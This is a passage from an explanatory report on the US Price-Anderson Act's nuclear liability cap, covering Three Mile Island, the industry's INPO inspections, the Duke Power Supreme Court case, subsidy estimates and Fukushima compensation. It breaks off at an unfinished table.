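A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so an accident this costly should be less likely at the modular plant, which is a fair reason to require less insurance. But the threshold applies to each unit, so a developer can avoid the second layer by dividing the same output among smaller reactors.

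The NRC can require more, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it has been studying the options. The agency may also change the rules for the smallest reactors. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) describes an April proposal meant to get such reactors to data centres, military bases and disaster areas faster. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 140 among the affected rules.

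### If the operator broke the safety rules

If an operator skipped required maintenance, hid this from inspectors and caused a $10 billion accident, then under the wording of the Act and the standard documents, victims would still be compensated and the operator's liability would still be capped.

The specimen policy for the primary layer has exclusions much like those in the 1957 law, and none for negligence or for breaking NRC rules. The specimen policy for the second layer pays losses above the primary layer, whoever was at fault. Actual policies can differ from these specimens, but the NRC must accept them as proof of financial protection.

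The insurers do have one strong safety power, which they can use only before an accident. They can inspect the plant at any time. If their inspector believes a condition is "unduly dangerous", he can ask the operator to correct it. If the operator refuses, the insurers can notify the NRC and suspend the operator's cover from midnight on the next business day. The operator would then lack the insurance its licence requires, and the NRC could shut the plant down. Other companies the policy protects, such as suppliers, would keep their cover unless the insurers held them responsible too.

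This power could hurt victims if a reactor had an accident during a suspension. The second layer would still pay, but probably only for losses above the usual $500 million. The operator would owe the first $500 million itself, and victims might not get all of it if the operator went bankrupt. The insurers could also dispute a claim if the operator broke a term of the policy, such as the duty to report an accident promptly and cooperate with them.

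For smaller reactors, the federal indemnity is even harder to lose. Under the standard agreement, the NRC must pay the public's claims even if the operator has broken its obligations or gone bankrupt. In those cases, it can refuse to pay only for damage to the operator's own property away from the plant.

Revoking the licence, the NRC's most severe penalty, ends the operator's business but does not remove its liability cap either. The operator must keep its insurance, and the indemnity agreement stays in force, until all the radioactive material has left the site, unless the NRC agrees otherwise. This makes sense, because a closed reactor full of fuel can still harm people.

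The cap has no exception for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Under the standard agreement, a claimant who intentionally caused the accident loses the benefit of the waived defences, but the agreement does not remove the cap for an operator who did the same.

The Act does not make clear whether courts can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, against the owner of a large reactor. It bans them against anyone for whom the government must make indemnity payments. Such an owner has an indemnity agreement, but the government would normally owe nothing under it. Federal district courts have disagreed about whether the ban applies. The NRC asked Congress to settle the matter in 2021, but Congress did not do so when it renewed the Act in 2024. Even if courts can award punitive damages, these would probably count towards the cap, so after a very large accident they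 would leave less for other victims.

The NRC can also seek fines and court orders against the operator, and can suspend or revoke its licence. People who wilfully break safety regulations can face criminal charges. The operator would also lose its reactor and the income from it. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to stabilise and clean up a damaged site, so an insurer would pay part of that cost.

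These threats are serious, and the loss of the plant may be the largest, but none of them grows with the harm to the public. An operator whose violation causes $40 billion of damage owes the same $165.9 million per reactor as an operator elsewhere that did nothing wrong.

The NRC could perhaps change this without denying victims compensation. The Act lets it add terms to the indemnity agreement if they serve the law's purposes, and the NRC already reserves the right to pay an owner's missed premium and then recover the money. The agreement gives it no similar right to recover money from an operator that caused an accident by breaking safety rules. Because victims cannot recover more than the cap, Congress would probably have to amend the Act before anyone could make the operator pay beyond it.

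### The renewal to 2065

In March 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, as part of a large spending bill. As before, the deadline applies only to new reactors.

The nuclear industry still regards the cap as essential for building any more reactors in the United States, and supporters add that the Act has cost taxpayers little. The United States has joined the international convention on nuclear liability, which would oblige it to replace the Act with something similar if the Act lapsed.

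Opponents still regard the Act as a subsidy because it reduces owners' insurance costs. Whether to have the Act at all is a separate question from why the extension had to last 40 years. The NRC had recommended only ten years, so that Congress could review the Act once it knew more about new reactor designs and the closure of old plants.

The shorter period was useful because Congress used earlier renewals to demand more from the industry, including the increase from $5 million to $63 million per reactor in 1988. In 2024 it changed the dates and raised a limit for government contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, but left the domestic terms unchanged. Automatic inflation adjustments now prevent the erosion that had made the original $560 million cap worth much less by 1982. They do not address the gap for small modular plants, the uncertainty over punitive damages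 or the fact that an operator whose violation causes an accident owes no more towards the damage than other owners do. Congress can amend the Act at any time, but the NRC's next required report on whether the Act needs changing is not due until the end of 2061.

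## Three Mile Island, 1979: the claims paid and the private inspection that followed

The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear power plant began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. A valve opened to relieve the rising pressure in the reactor but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, but some radioactive gas escaped.

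Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The owner's losses were many times larger and probably did more than the claims to change how the industry ran its plants.

### The claims

Two days after the accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around the plant. The insurers were ready to pay by then, according to the NRC. Their adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

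Residents then brought a class action for economic loss, which settled for $25 million (Wood 1981, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*). The insurers made their main payment in February 1981, almost two years after the accident. By then they had paid or agreed to pay about $28 million and had set aside another $50 million, slightly more than they turned out to need.

The injury claims took more than twenty years. *In re TMI Litigation Cases Consolidated II* (1996), a ruling by the federal district court in central Pennsylvania, lists more than 2,000 plaintiffs. Their cases had moved between courts for years. According to *In re TMI Litigation Consolidated Proceedings*, these disputes led Congress to amend the Act so that federal courts could hear such claims.

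The U.S. District Court noted that the defendants admitted exceeding a federal limit on radioactive releases and so breaching their duty of care. But they denied that the release was large enough to have caused the plaintiffs' illnesses. The court considered the claims of ten test plaintiffs and excluded most of their expert evidence on radiation doses as unreliable, as Judge McKee describes in the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999). Without that evidence, the ten could not connect their tumours to the accident, and the district court ruled against them without a trial. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling against the ten but did not let it bind the other plaintiffs. The litigation ended in 2003.

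The defendants kept all their protection despite the admitted breach. The insurers paid for the settlements and the lawyers. The total was about half of the $140 million that private insurers then provided, so no reactor owner had to pay a retrospective premium.

### Whether the waiver applied

The waiver of legal defences did not apply, because the NRC decided in 1980 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Officials estimated that the highest dose to anyone outside the plant was about 0.1 rem, far below the radiation test's threshold of 20 rems.

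According to ELR's *In re TMI* (1996), a summary of an appeals court ruling, 42 plaintiffs who had sued in Mississippi lost because Pennsylvania law gave them only two years to bring a claim. Had the waiver applied, they could have sued up to three years after learning of their injury and its cause. It would have changed little for the test plaintiffs, because victims must still prove that radiation caused the harm.

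### The owner's own losses

Unit 2 had been in commercial service for only three months, and it never ran again. The NRC ordered the undamaged Unit 1 to stay shut, and it did not restart until October 1985. The table compares the main costs, excluding the value of Unit 2. The Unit 1 figure uses an assumed cost of $2 million a week for replacement electricity, which was the most that the industry's own insurance would pay for an idle reactor in 1981. The true cost at many plants was higher.

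| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims and legal costs | $71 million | Liability insurers |
| Cleaning up Unit 2 | About $1 billion, as estimated in 1981 | Property insurers, up to $300 million; the owner, its customers and others paid the rest |
| Replacing Unit 1's electricity for six and a half years | About $680 million | The owner and its customers |

The claims were the smallest of these costs, and insurance covered all of them, so liability to the public alone would have given owners little reason to change. They would have had a stronger reason in the accident as a whole, which showed that a stuck valve and a confused crew could ruin a utility.

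Other reactor owners also had reason to worry. Many reactors shut down for a time after the accident, and the NRC soon required expensive changes across the industry. A second accident at any plant might have had much worse consequences for all of them.

The commentator Jack Devanney gives the Act more of the credit. He says the accident made owners realise that the retrospective premium had turned them into each other's insurers, so they set up their own inspectors. The premium did give each owner a stake in the others' safety, but in 1979 it was at most $5 million per reactor, about the cost of two and a half weeks of replacement electricity on the figure used above. Fear of losing their own plants better explains why the owners set up the inspectors.

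### The industry's own inspectors

Within a year of the accident, nuclear plant owners had founded the Atlanta-based Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law or government order required it. *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article in Reason magazine from INPO's first year, puts INPO's annual budget at $11 million. The article proposed abolishing the NRC, repealing the Act and letting insurers enforce safety standards. Congress kept both the NRC and the Act, so INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator that can close a plant.

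INPO sends teams to inspect each plant. They present their findings to the utility's senior executives and rate the plant on a scale where 5 is the worst. INPO returns sooner to plants with poor ratings. It also accredits training programmes and passes on lessons from mishaps at one plant to operators at others. In the mid-1980s it tracked emergency reactor shutdowns and studied their causes. The industry had set a goal for 1985 of no more than three unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor, and by 1990 the average was about 1.6.

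INPO normally keeps its ratings private, so plant staff can speak more freely, but neighbours and investors cannot use a bad rating to pressure the owner. That pressure has to come from other executives, whose own plants would suffer if a badly run one had an accident.

INPO also has the industry's interests to defend. In 1982 it concluded that a government-sponsored estimate of the risk of severe core damage was thirty times too high.

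### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining, and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". He also met the two executives in private. The company responded with improvement plans but, in Pate's view, was defensive about its part in the problems. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. That autumn INPO improved the plant's rating to 4.

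On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) adds that managers had failed to identify and correct the problem. The company's own interviews, which it was slow to let INPO see, included allegations that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

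INPO's Pate then bypassed the executives and told the board's committee in August 1987 that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. A panel from across the industry also told the executives that they were failing to accept responsibility.

Pate repeated these warnings to the board in a letter of 11 January 1988. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). J. L. Everett was still chief executive when the company issued its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) on 12 February, but he had a successor by the time the company reported its progress to the NRC. According to Trout's summary of *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), the standard history of INPO, Joseph Rees credits INPO with bringing about the removal of both the chief executive and the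 chief operating officer.

INPO put strong pressure on the board, but it had been warning the executives for more than two years before the NRC stepped in, and Peach Bottom kept running even after INPO gave it the worst possible rating. Only the NRC could make the company lose money for ignoring the problem, and the board acted only when the plant was earning nothing and could not reopen without the agency's approval. The NRC wrote that the company produced an adequate plan only after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations.

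### How inspections affect insurance

The accident also led the owners to create Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which is an insurance company owned by its customers. NEIL at first paid for replacement electricity when an accident kept a reactor out of service. Its early terms left owners with good reasons to be careful, because it paid nothing for the first 26 weeks, paid no more than $2 million a week after that, and did not cover government-ordered shutdowns. An owner in Philadelphia Electric's position would have received nothing under those terms for the electricity it lost.

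After Three Mile Island, the NRC also began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. NEIL is now the only company that sells this cover to licensees, and Trout reports that its members must belong to INPO. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but an owner that left would risk losing insurance that the NRC requires. The membership condition is continuing, unlike a one-time safety review, though an owner can stay a member with a very poor rating.

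INPO's ratings also influence what NEIL charges, so a badly run plant can cost more to insure. The incentive is probably modest. In 1981 NEIL's basic premium for a one-reactor plant was about $1.5 million a year, less than the cost of replacing one week's electricity.

Liability insurance has its own inspections. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs nuclear engineers who regularly visit the plants and give the owners reports and recommendations. The visits produce an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the site's basic premium, as Trout explains.

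Trout cites a comparison by John Gudgel, a researcher on insurance and technological risk, which found that these factors tend to agree with NRC reports and a usually private INPO safety index. This suggests that ANI charges more where other inspectors also see problems. It does not show that the surcharges make plants safer, or that ANI finds problems the others miss, since all three examine the same plants and may rely on much of the same information. A later article, Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the whole system as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, which is another reason to be careful about crediting any one of them.

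The surcharges are also small compared with a reactor's income. If a poor rating added 20% to a $1.1 million annual premium, the surcharge would be $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 each, so the surcharge would equal less than six hours of revenue.

### What the premiums predicted

If insurers are to reward safety, they need a reasonable idea of the risk. The evidence from the 1970s is fairly good for them. In 1973, Pennsylvania's former insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, used their prices to estimate the chance of a serious accident for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island itself. The insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover in the highest layer, and he calculated that 58% of that was available to pay claims:

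$1,000 × 0.58 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700 a year

Wood applied the same method to insurance premiums for smaller losses. For an accident causing $25 million of damage, as at Three Mile Island, the premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor per year, while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study implied 1 in 33,000. US reactors had run for a total of about 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

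Trout makes a different comparison, citing a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to infer a rate of about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. The government study had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The last column below shows the probability of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years under each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Type of accident | Chance per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
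|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | $25 million in damage | 1 in 1,060 | 38% |
| Government study, 1975 | $25 million in damage | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5% |
| Premiums in 1981 | Serious accident | 1 in 400 | 71% |
| Government study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% |

Wood's comparison is the better test because it uses prices from before the accident and the same damage for both estimates. Insurers set their 1981 prices after Three Mile Island. The 1981 study also gave a wide range, about 1 in 200 to 1 in 750, for accidents that would lead to large insurance claims, and such accidents do not always involve a core melt.

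Premiums are an imperfect guide to what insurers believe, partly because they include extra money for taking on an unfamiliar risk. The manager of the pools also said that no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, a minimum that would apply even if an accident were almost impossible. The Three Mile Island accident was about 25 times more likely under the insurers' 1973 estimate than under the government's. This is strong evidence that the government study was too optimistic about 1970s reactors, though one accident cannot establish the true accident rate.

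Trout overstates the evidence in saying that a 1992 NRC study confirmed the insurers' greater accuracy. The study, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), found that the risk had fallen since the 1970s but warned that the absolute figures were very uncertain. US reactors have now run for more than 4,000 further reactor-years without another accident that damaged a core. At the insurers' 1981 estimate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten. Either that estimate was too high or reactors became much safer, and there is good evidence that they did become safer.

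### Did insurance make reactors safer?

The timing makes it harder to credit the Act's insurance requirement with improving safety. Owners had already been required to carry liability insurance for 22 years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The big changes of the following decade were in the NRC's rules, INPO's inspections and what owners knew an accident could cost them.

Taylor, the NRC's most senior staff official, attributed the fall in serious near-accidents "in large measure" to regulation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better backup pumps and water supplies for cooling, and the reliability of those systems rose by a factor of 5 to 100. It also had owners redesign control rooms to make the state of the plant easier to see. Under new emergency procedures, operators responded to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause. These changes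 directly addressed the mistakes made at Three Mile Island.

The NRC was judging its own work in this report, but it shared the credit. It called INPO's inspections a significant factor and said that the separate contributions of the NRC, INPO and the utilities "cannot be measured". Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear with financial regulation, also give INPO's monitoring and incentives much of the credit for the industry's record.

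Insurance probably helped prevent accidents through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO, which makes it hard for an owner to leave. But the Act created neither body. There is no similar evidence that the liability insurance the Act does require prevented accidents. Inspections by the liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, may well have prevented some, but nobody can observe how the same plants would have performed without them.

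### The case for insurers as regulators

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law scholars, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers are often poor regulators. Monitoring customers is expensive, and past claims are of little use in predicting rare disasters. If an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results and offer the same customers a lower price. Strict safety demands may drive customers away, and an insurer that gives bad advice may be sued.

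Trout replies that most of these problems are absent in nuclear insurance. ANI has no competitor for the liability cover that owners must buy, so no rival can copy its work, and customers who find it too strict cannot switch to another insurer. It sells a few large policies, so it is worthwhile to send engineers to each site. NEIL's customers own the company, so they share the savings when it prevents a loss. Trout notes that even the sceptics think mutuals and specialised insurers can reduce losses. He presents insurance as an addition to government regulation, not a full replacement for it.

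This is a good answer to the points about competition, but a monopoly can also be lax without losing customers, because they have nowhere else to go. A large loss may also have little effect on the insurers behind a pool. According to the 1981 study that Trout cites, the largest possible nuclear loss would have cost the member companies it sampled no more than 10% of a year's profit. Most insurers' annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island.

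Policy limits weaken the insurers' incentive further. ANI would pay $500 million whether an accident did $1 billion or $40 billion of damage to the public. NEIL covers the plant and not its neighbours. Both companies gain from preventing an accident, but neither would save anything if better evacuation plans or stronger containment reduced the public's losses from $40 billion to $1 billion.

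## Does the cap encourage carelessness? The Supreme Court case of 1978 and the estimates since

Nine months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Supreme Court ruled on whether the liability cap makes the nuclear industry careless. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas had sued the federal regulator and the plants' owner, Duke Power, in 1973. They asked the courts to strike down the cap, then $560 million, because an accident could ruin their property and leave them with little compensation.

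### The trial court and the Supreme Court

In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), Judge McMillan ruled for the plants' neighbours after four days of hearings and a tour of one plant. He found a real chance of an accident that would cost more than the cap. He held that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible damage, that victims got nothing of value in exchange for it, and that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among builders and owners.

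He defended that last finding in one paragraph. He accepted that a meltdown would devastate even the largest utility, but thought a low limit on what a company owes the public must still weaken its reasons to be careful. He gave no example of a company that had skipped a precaution because of the cap, and he had been impressed on the tour by the competence and discipline of Duke's staff. His finding was a prediction about incentives, but the evidence at the hearings had mostly concerned the likelihood and consequences of an accident.

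The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* Six justices upheld the Act, and the other three thought the courts should not have heard the case. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the majority that the finding of irresponsibility "simply cannot withstand careful scrutiny". His reasons were that the cap did not weaken the detailed review every reactor had to pass to get a licence, and that in an accident "the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest damages".

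The Court treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which challengers can overturn only by showing that Congress acted irrationally. Congress could therefore keep the cap even if it made owners somewhat less careful.

### What the Court's answer assumes

Burger's first reason assumes that the regulator can ensure safety on its own. A cap leaves the licence review unchanged, but it can affect how much an owner does beyond the rules, or how closely the owner follows them when no inspector is present. Burger described the review of applications to build and operate a plant, but much of the care an owner takes comes in the decades afterwards. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments in a licensed plant, and those at Peach Bottom slept on shift.

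The economist Anthony Heyes argues in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2002) that a cap shifts the burden of preventing such lapses onto the NRC. To remove an owner's opportunities to cut corners, regulators would have to leave it no discretion over safety, which he thinks might amount to running the plant themselves.

Burger's second reason is stronger, and the accident at Three Mile Island soon supported it, since the owner lost far more than the neighbours claimed. But the utility suffers the largest damages only when an accident does relatively little harm to the public. Suppose an owner loses $5 billion in plant and income that its insurance does not replace. If claims and legal costs come to $71 million, as at Three Mile Island, the owner bears about 99% of the total loss. If the accident does $100 billion of damage to the public, the owner pays at most $166 million on top of its own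 loss under today's rules, and bears about 5% of the total.

Owners can also insure against part of the loss. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, finds the cover available for on-site damage and lost income is far higher than the maximum the industry states for damage to other people.

The Court did not answer the judge's point about builders. A company that makes valves has no reactor to lose, yet the Act protects it too. Suppliers cared a great deal about liability, and in the mid-1970s reactor manufacturers demanded cancellation clauses because of it. A Duke vice-president testified that he would recommend building without the Act, but that several suppliers had told him they required it.

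The Court accepted this evidence when it decided that the neighbours had a right to sue, agreeing that Duke would probably have been unable to finish and run the plants without the cap. If the threat of liability is enough to drive companies out of the industry, removing it seems more likely to affect how careful they are. But the cap might still have no effect on care if the fear of ruin determines whether a company enters the industry and inspections determine how it behaves afterwards.

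### How to measure the subsidy

Critics also call the cap a subsidy. The usual measure is the expected loss above the cap:

subsidy = ∫ (*L* − *C*) *f*(*L*) d*L*, taken over all losses *L* greater than *C*

Here *L* is the damage from an accident, *C* is the cap and *f*(*L*) describes how often a reactor has accidents of each size. The integral multiplies each accident's damage above the cap by the yearly chance of that accident and adds up the results.

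If only one large accident is possible, the calculation is a single multiplication. For a $100 billion accident with a chance of one in a million a year, and a cap of $16 billion,

($100 billion − $16 billion) × 1/1,000,000 = $84,000 per reactor a year

If the chance is one in 100,000, the subsidy is $840,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran all year and sold its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would earn about $350 million, so the subsidy would be about a quarter of 1% of its revenue.

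The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows *f*(*L*) for very large losses, because no US accident has come close to the cap.

### The estimates

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer these chances from insurance prices. They fitted a standard curve, the log-logistic, to the price insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They then used the curve to calculate the expected loss above the cap. The result was $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

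In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the original article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out a mistake in the calculation. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents causing less than $160 million of damage, but insurers also paid the first $160 million of damage from larger accidents. Part of the premium therefore covered large accidents, so fewer accidents in total were enough to explain it. The correction reduced the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

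Even the corrected figures depend mostly on the curve. The NRC's worst case was an accident of at least $10 billion with a chance of eight in ten million a year. An accident of exactly $10 billion at those odds adds only $8,000 a year to the expected loss, so nearly all of the $13.3 million must come from accidents whose likelihood neither the insurers nor the NRC had stated.

The method's curve fitting also looks unsound. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to Canada, making a $10 billion accident ten times more likely raised the estimated subsidy by only 11%. The method multiplies two ratios, each comparing the curve with one of the known facts, and selects a curve for which their product is close to one. A large error in one ratio can therefore cancel a large error in the other. A log-logistic curve that exactly meets both conditions Heyes and Liston-Heyes give for the United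 States implies that expected losses above the old $560 million cap are only about $70,000 a year.

Heyes later called both sets of estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds, and he doubted that anyone there did. In *Regulation* he guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range is not credible either. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, 30 cents would come to $2.6 billion a year, more than seven times the revenue in the example above. His own corrected estimate of $2.3 million is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, below the low end of the range.

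The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, used engineers' estimates instead in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 report on nuclear power. It took the chance of a fatal accident from an NRC study of a plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a government model of an accident near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

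The figures it gives for this calculation do not produce that answer. It describes an accident of about $500 billion that happens three times in 100 million years, which gives

$500 billion × 3/100,000,000 = $15,000 a year

The accident would have to happen about 120 times in 100 million years for the figure to reach $600,000. The Congressional Budget Office does not explain the difference, and warns against treating its estimate as precise. Its broader conclusion is more reliable, because even $6 million a year would add only about 1% to the cost of the electricity.

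The table compares these estimates by how often a $100 billion accident would have to happen to justify each one, ignoring inflation.

| Estimate | Cap | Subsidy per reactor a year | Equivalent rate of $100 billion accidents, per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560 million | $60 million | 1 in 1,700 years |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, before 1982 | $560 million | $13.3 million | 1 in 7,500 years |
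| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $7 billion | $22 million | 1 in 4,200 years |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after 1988 | $7 billion | $2.3 million | 1 in 40,000 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $10 billion | $600,000 | 1 in 150,000 years |

The higher caps explain part of the range, but the main disagreement is about how often large accidents happen. As in the 1970s, insurers' prices implied that accidents were much more likely than engineers' studies suggested. Dubin and Rothwell calculated in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987) that premiums in the 1980s implied a serious accident about once every 110 reactor-years, a rate at least 30 times the NRC's estimate. Premiums also cover uncertainty and overheads, so subsidy estimates based on them are probably too high.

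### Fukushima and unlimited liability

The engineers' estimates may be too low. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the damage from accidents that killed nobody might not exceed the $10 billion cap. The 2011 Fukushima accident showed that evacuation, lost business and contaminated land can cost far more than that, regardless of how many people die.

The plant's operator, TEPCO, had paid ¥11.74 trillion in compensation by 31 July 2026, according to *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026), a progress report from its Fukushima office. Almost two-thirds went to businesses and to costs such as decontamination. At ¥159 to the dollar, the rate in April 2026, the total is about $74 billion, roughly 4.5 times the US limit of $16.3 billion. TEPCO made most of the payments when the yen was stronger, so the gap would be wider at those exchange rates.

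Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, puts Japan's liabilities at more than 15 times the US fund. It bases this on the Japanese government's estimate of cleanup costs, which is a broader measure than compensation. Compensation is closer to what the Price-Anderson Act would cover, since the Act excludes damage to the plant itself.

Fukushima also allows a rough check on the subsidy estimates. Reactors worldwide have had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. If US reactors faced the same odds of a $74 billion accident, the expected loss above the cap would be about $5.8 million per reactor a year, or 1.7% of the revenue in the earlier example. This figure is useful because it is based on actual accidents, but it is probably too high for US reactors, which differ from Chernobyl's in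 design and mostly do not face Fukushima's tsunami risk.

TEPCO's unlimited liability also applies without proof of fault, and courts still enforce that rule. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports a September ruling in favour of 103 plaintiffs. The court held TEPCO responsible regardless of negligence but did not hold the government responsible.

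TEPCO could not pay these sums from its own money. By July 2026 it had received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the state and ¥11.55 trillion in grants from the state-backed compensation corporation, according to a notice about its 171st request for funds (TEPCO 2026). These payments cover almost everything it has paid to victims. Only the indemnity contract, which provided 1.6% of the total, was in place before the accident.

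For victims, the money available mattered more than the lack of a legal limit. The US scheme would cover about 22% of a $74 billion accident with money the industry has already promised. Japan set no limit on liability but had far less money ready. In both countries, the state is likely to pay the rest.

But unlimited liability still affects who pays in the end. TEPCO has remained liable for each new claim, and it pays yearly contributions to the corporation, as do Japan's other nuclear operators. A US owner would owe victims nothing beyond the cap.

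Fukushima is weak evidence on whether unlimited liability makes operators more careful. Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident, but nobody knows how TEPCO would have behaved with a cap. TEPCO also could not have paid for damage on this scale, so a cap might have made little difference. Its shareholders did lose heavily, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

### A subsidy is different from a weak incentive

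A liability scheme can subsidize the industry, encourage carelessness, or do both, though people often treat the two as one complaint. The size of the subsidy depends on how much the industry as a whole avoids paying, while an owner's incentive to take care depends on how much it would save by making its own plant safer.

Suppose an owner has one reactor and $10 billion of other assets, and each of the 95 reactors in the US scheme has a one in 100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident. The table shows what the owner would pay the public on average under three arrangements, and how much of that it would save by halving the risk at its own plant. The figures exclude the loss of the reactor.

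| Arrangement | Expected payment a year | Saving from halving the owner's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full insurance, at a fair price that follows the risk | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Ordinary liability, no insurance, bankruptcy after $10 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Price-Anderson Act, $16 billion cap | $160,000 | $830 |

The Act gives this owner a subsidy of $840,000 a year compared with full insurance, but makes the owner pay $60,000 more than under ordinary liability, because the owner must contribute after accidents at other plants. Most of the dispute over whether the Act is a subsidy results from the choice between these two comparisons. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that there has been "no direct subsidy", and that the public is better protected than it would be if a bankrupt company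 were the only source of money. Full insurance is the better standard for judging whether nuclear power pays its costs, while ordinary liability is a better guide to what would happen if Congress repealed the Act without replacing it.

The incentive is weak whichever comparison one uses. The Act cuts the reward for halving the risk from $50,000 to $830, or to about $3,300 if the price of the owner's $500 million insurance policy changed in proportion to the risk. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that pooling gives an owner no financial reason to consider hazards particular to its own plant or location. This is right about the shared payments, which make up most of the fund, but slightly too strong overall, because liability insurers adjust their premiums for location and safety, and an owner can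 still lose its reactor.

A higher cap would therefore reduce the subsidy but might not make anyone more careful. If every owner's share doubled, the fund would nearly double, but the owner in the example would save only $1,660 by halving its risk.

### Evidence on carelessness

Heyes thought the logic for why the cap would make plants less safe was clear, but he found "little or no hard empirical results" on whether it does.

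Canadian courts ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar cap. The economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap must raise the risk of an accident, but said he could not tell whether the increase was 13%, 35% or some other figure. He also relied on an internal memo from the operator, Ontario Hydro, which in his view showed that the company had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives when improvements were expensive. Most companies do that with or without a cap, so the memo is more useful as evidence that regulation leaves an operator some choices.

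The most detailed work on the incentive is the 1987 paper by Dubin and Rothwell. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered owners to install safety improvements, such as screens that show operators the most important information, but set no common deadline. Owners had a reason to wait because the equipment was getting cheaper. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long a profit-maximising owner would delay, assuming that the improvements would initially cost $17 million and would cut the annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

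| Maximum payment after an accident, per reactor | Delay if everyone pays the same | Delay if installing the improvements cuts the payment by 30% |
|---|---|---|
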